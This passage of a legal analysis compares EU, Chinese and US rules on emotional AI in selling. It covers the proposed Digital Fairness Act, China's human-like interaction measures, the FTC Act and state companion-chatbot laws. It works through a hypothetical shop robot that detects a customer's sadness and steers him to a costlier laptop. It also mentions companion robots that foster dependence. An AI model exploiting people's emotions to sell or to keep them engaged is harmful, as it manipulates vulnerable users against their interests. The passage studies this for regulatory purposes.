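Two other articles deal with personalisation, but neither fits the laptop sale well. Article 12 would ban targeted advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data as the GDPR defines it. The man is an adult, a label of sadness may not count as sensitive data, and a recommendation in a conversation may not count as an advertisement.

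Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The robot recommended a different product at the same price everyone else would pay, so it didn't personalise a price. If it had charged him more, the shop could still argue that a detector with so many false alarms doesn't give it reasonable certainty, even if the detector earned it money.

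According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. Such a ban would have fitted the sad customer's case better than anything in Articles 12 and 13, if it treated a robot's recommendation as advertising.

The proposal does more about robots that buy things for their owners. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. Consumers would choose whether to confirm all contracts, some or none. If the provider is paid to propose a contract or has a conflict of interest, the software would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. A home robot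 that reorders groceries for a woman with dementia would therefore have to ask her before buying a sponsored brand, but she might confirm without understanding. Article 26 also wouldn't apply if the robot arranged a loan, because it doesn't cover financial services.

Another article would let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Being able to switch these features off is weak protection for a lonely owner whose companion says it needs her.

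The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for certain cross-border infringements. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the EU KIDS Act. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the proposal covers AI companions and general chatbots and would require safeguards against designs likely to create emotional dependence, limits on the use of earlier conversations, and child-safety testing. The firm does not expect adoption before 2028.

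### China

China regulates emotional AI more directly. Its interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, include rules on emotional manipulation and dependence.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued a draft that prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. The draft also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or create dependence. It required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and it required companion services to let users leave easily. The rule on leaving addresses the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

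The draft also obliged providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. EU law treats emotion recognition mainly as a risk, but the Chinese draft also used it as a safeguard. A provider that complied would collect much of the information a dishonest seller would want. The draft limited third parties' access to users' conversations, but a company that both made the robot and sold the products would not need to share them.

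The draft covered services for the public that simulated human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interacted emotionally through text, images, sound, video or other means. A companion robot such as Haier's Haiwa could meet that description, since having a body does not in itself exempt it. The shop robot is a borderline case because it shows sympathy for only a few minutes while serving a customer. The measures won't apply to the laptop sale if regulators treat them as rules for lasting companionship.

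China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 could still stop the shop from using the camera. It allows image-collecting devices in public places only where public security requires them, and it forbids using the images for anything else, such as looking for sad customers, unless the person gives separate consent. The law also bars companies from using automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices. As in Europe, this ban doesn't clearly cover recommending a more expensive product at its normal price.

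### The United States

In the United States, the main applicable federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. It does not mention robots or emotions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can call a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

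The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness helps both sides. The agency wrote that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the chain's €4.2 million, or its equivalent in dollars, could count even if no single customer lost much. But it also wrote that emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the case would have to rest on what customers overpaid. Customers could hardly have avoided a tactic they could not notice, although the shop would reply that they could have bought the cheaper laptop.

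Deception requires a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The robot told the truth about both laptops. The FTC would have a stronger case if the robot had said it was recommending whatever suited him best, or if the shop had promised customers that it didn't analyse their emotions.

The FTC has acted on related technology. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security in its shops, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2025 it accused Apitor, a maker of robot toys, of letting a third party collect children's location data without their parents' consent. The same month it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.ai's developer, to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots. None of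 these actions concerned a robot that used people's emotions to sell. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

State laws are more specific, but most concern companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break when the operator knows the user is a minor. Its definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so the law probably doesn't cover the shop robot. It could cover a companion robot that has a lasting relationship with its user.

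Neither law bans sympathetic selling. A 2025 Utah law comes closer, restricting mental health chatbots from using what a person tells them to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy. If it also covered shops, it would have stopped the robot from turning "a terrible week" into a sales approach.

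Some states regulate other parts of the sale. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more. Companies may argue that software which reads an expression without identifying anyone collects neither. New York requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but this would not cover using the data to steer a recommendation.

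Legislators have also proposed rules for children. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. In January 2026 state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which would halt sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years. In Congress, the GUARD Act of October 2025 proposed barring minors from using AI companions. A 2026 Washington State bill, HB 2225, barred companion chatbots from using certain techniques on minors, including asking for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship.

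### The sale under each system

| Law | What it bans | What it requires | What it leaves open for the shop robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manipulation, or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, that is likely to cause significant harm; inferring emotions at work and in education | Telling people about emotion recognition from biometric data, since August 2026; duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Whether a €300 upgrade can be significant harm, and how to treat emotions inferred only from words |
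| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unfair, misleading and aggressive selling, without a threshold of significant harm | Material information for the customer's decision | Whether sympathy can be undue influence |
| GDPR | Processing without a legal basis; most uses of sensitive data without explicit consent | Information when the shop collects the data; fair processing | Whether a label such as "sad" is sensitive |
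| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed, not yet law) | Manipulative online interfaces and ten blacklisted designs; some targeted advertising and pricing | Disclosure and confirmation when a shopping agent has a conflict of interest | Whether a robot's speech is an online interface, and how grave a customer's distress must be |
| China's measures and data law | Emotional manipulation by human-like interaction services; use of public-place images for other purposes without separate consent | Under the December 2025 draft, break reminders, an easy exit and checks for dependence | Whether a short sales conversation counts as emotional interaction |
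| US federal law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Parental consent for collecting young children's data online | Whether small overpayments by many customers make the tactic unfair |
| US state laws | In Utah, using conversations with mental health chatbots to target advertisements | In California and New York, disclosure and suicide procedures for companion chatbots; in Illinois, consent for some biometric data | Most emotional selling to adults in shops |
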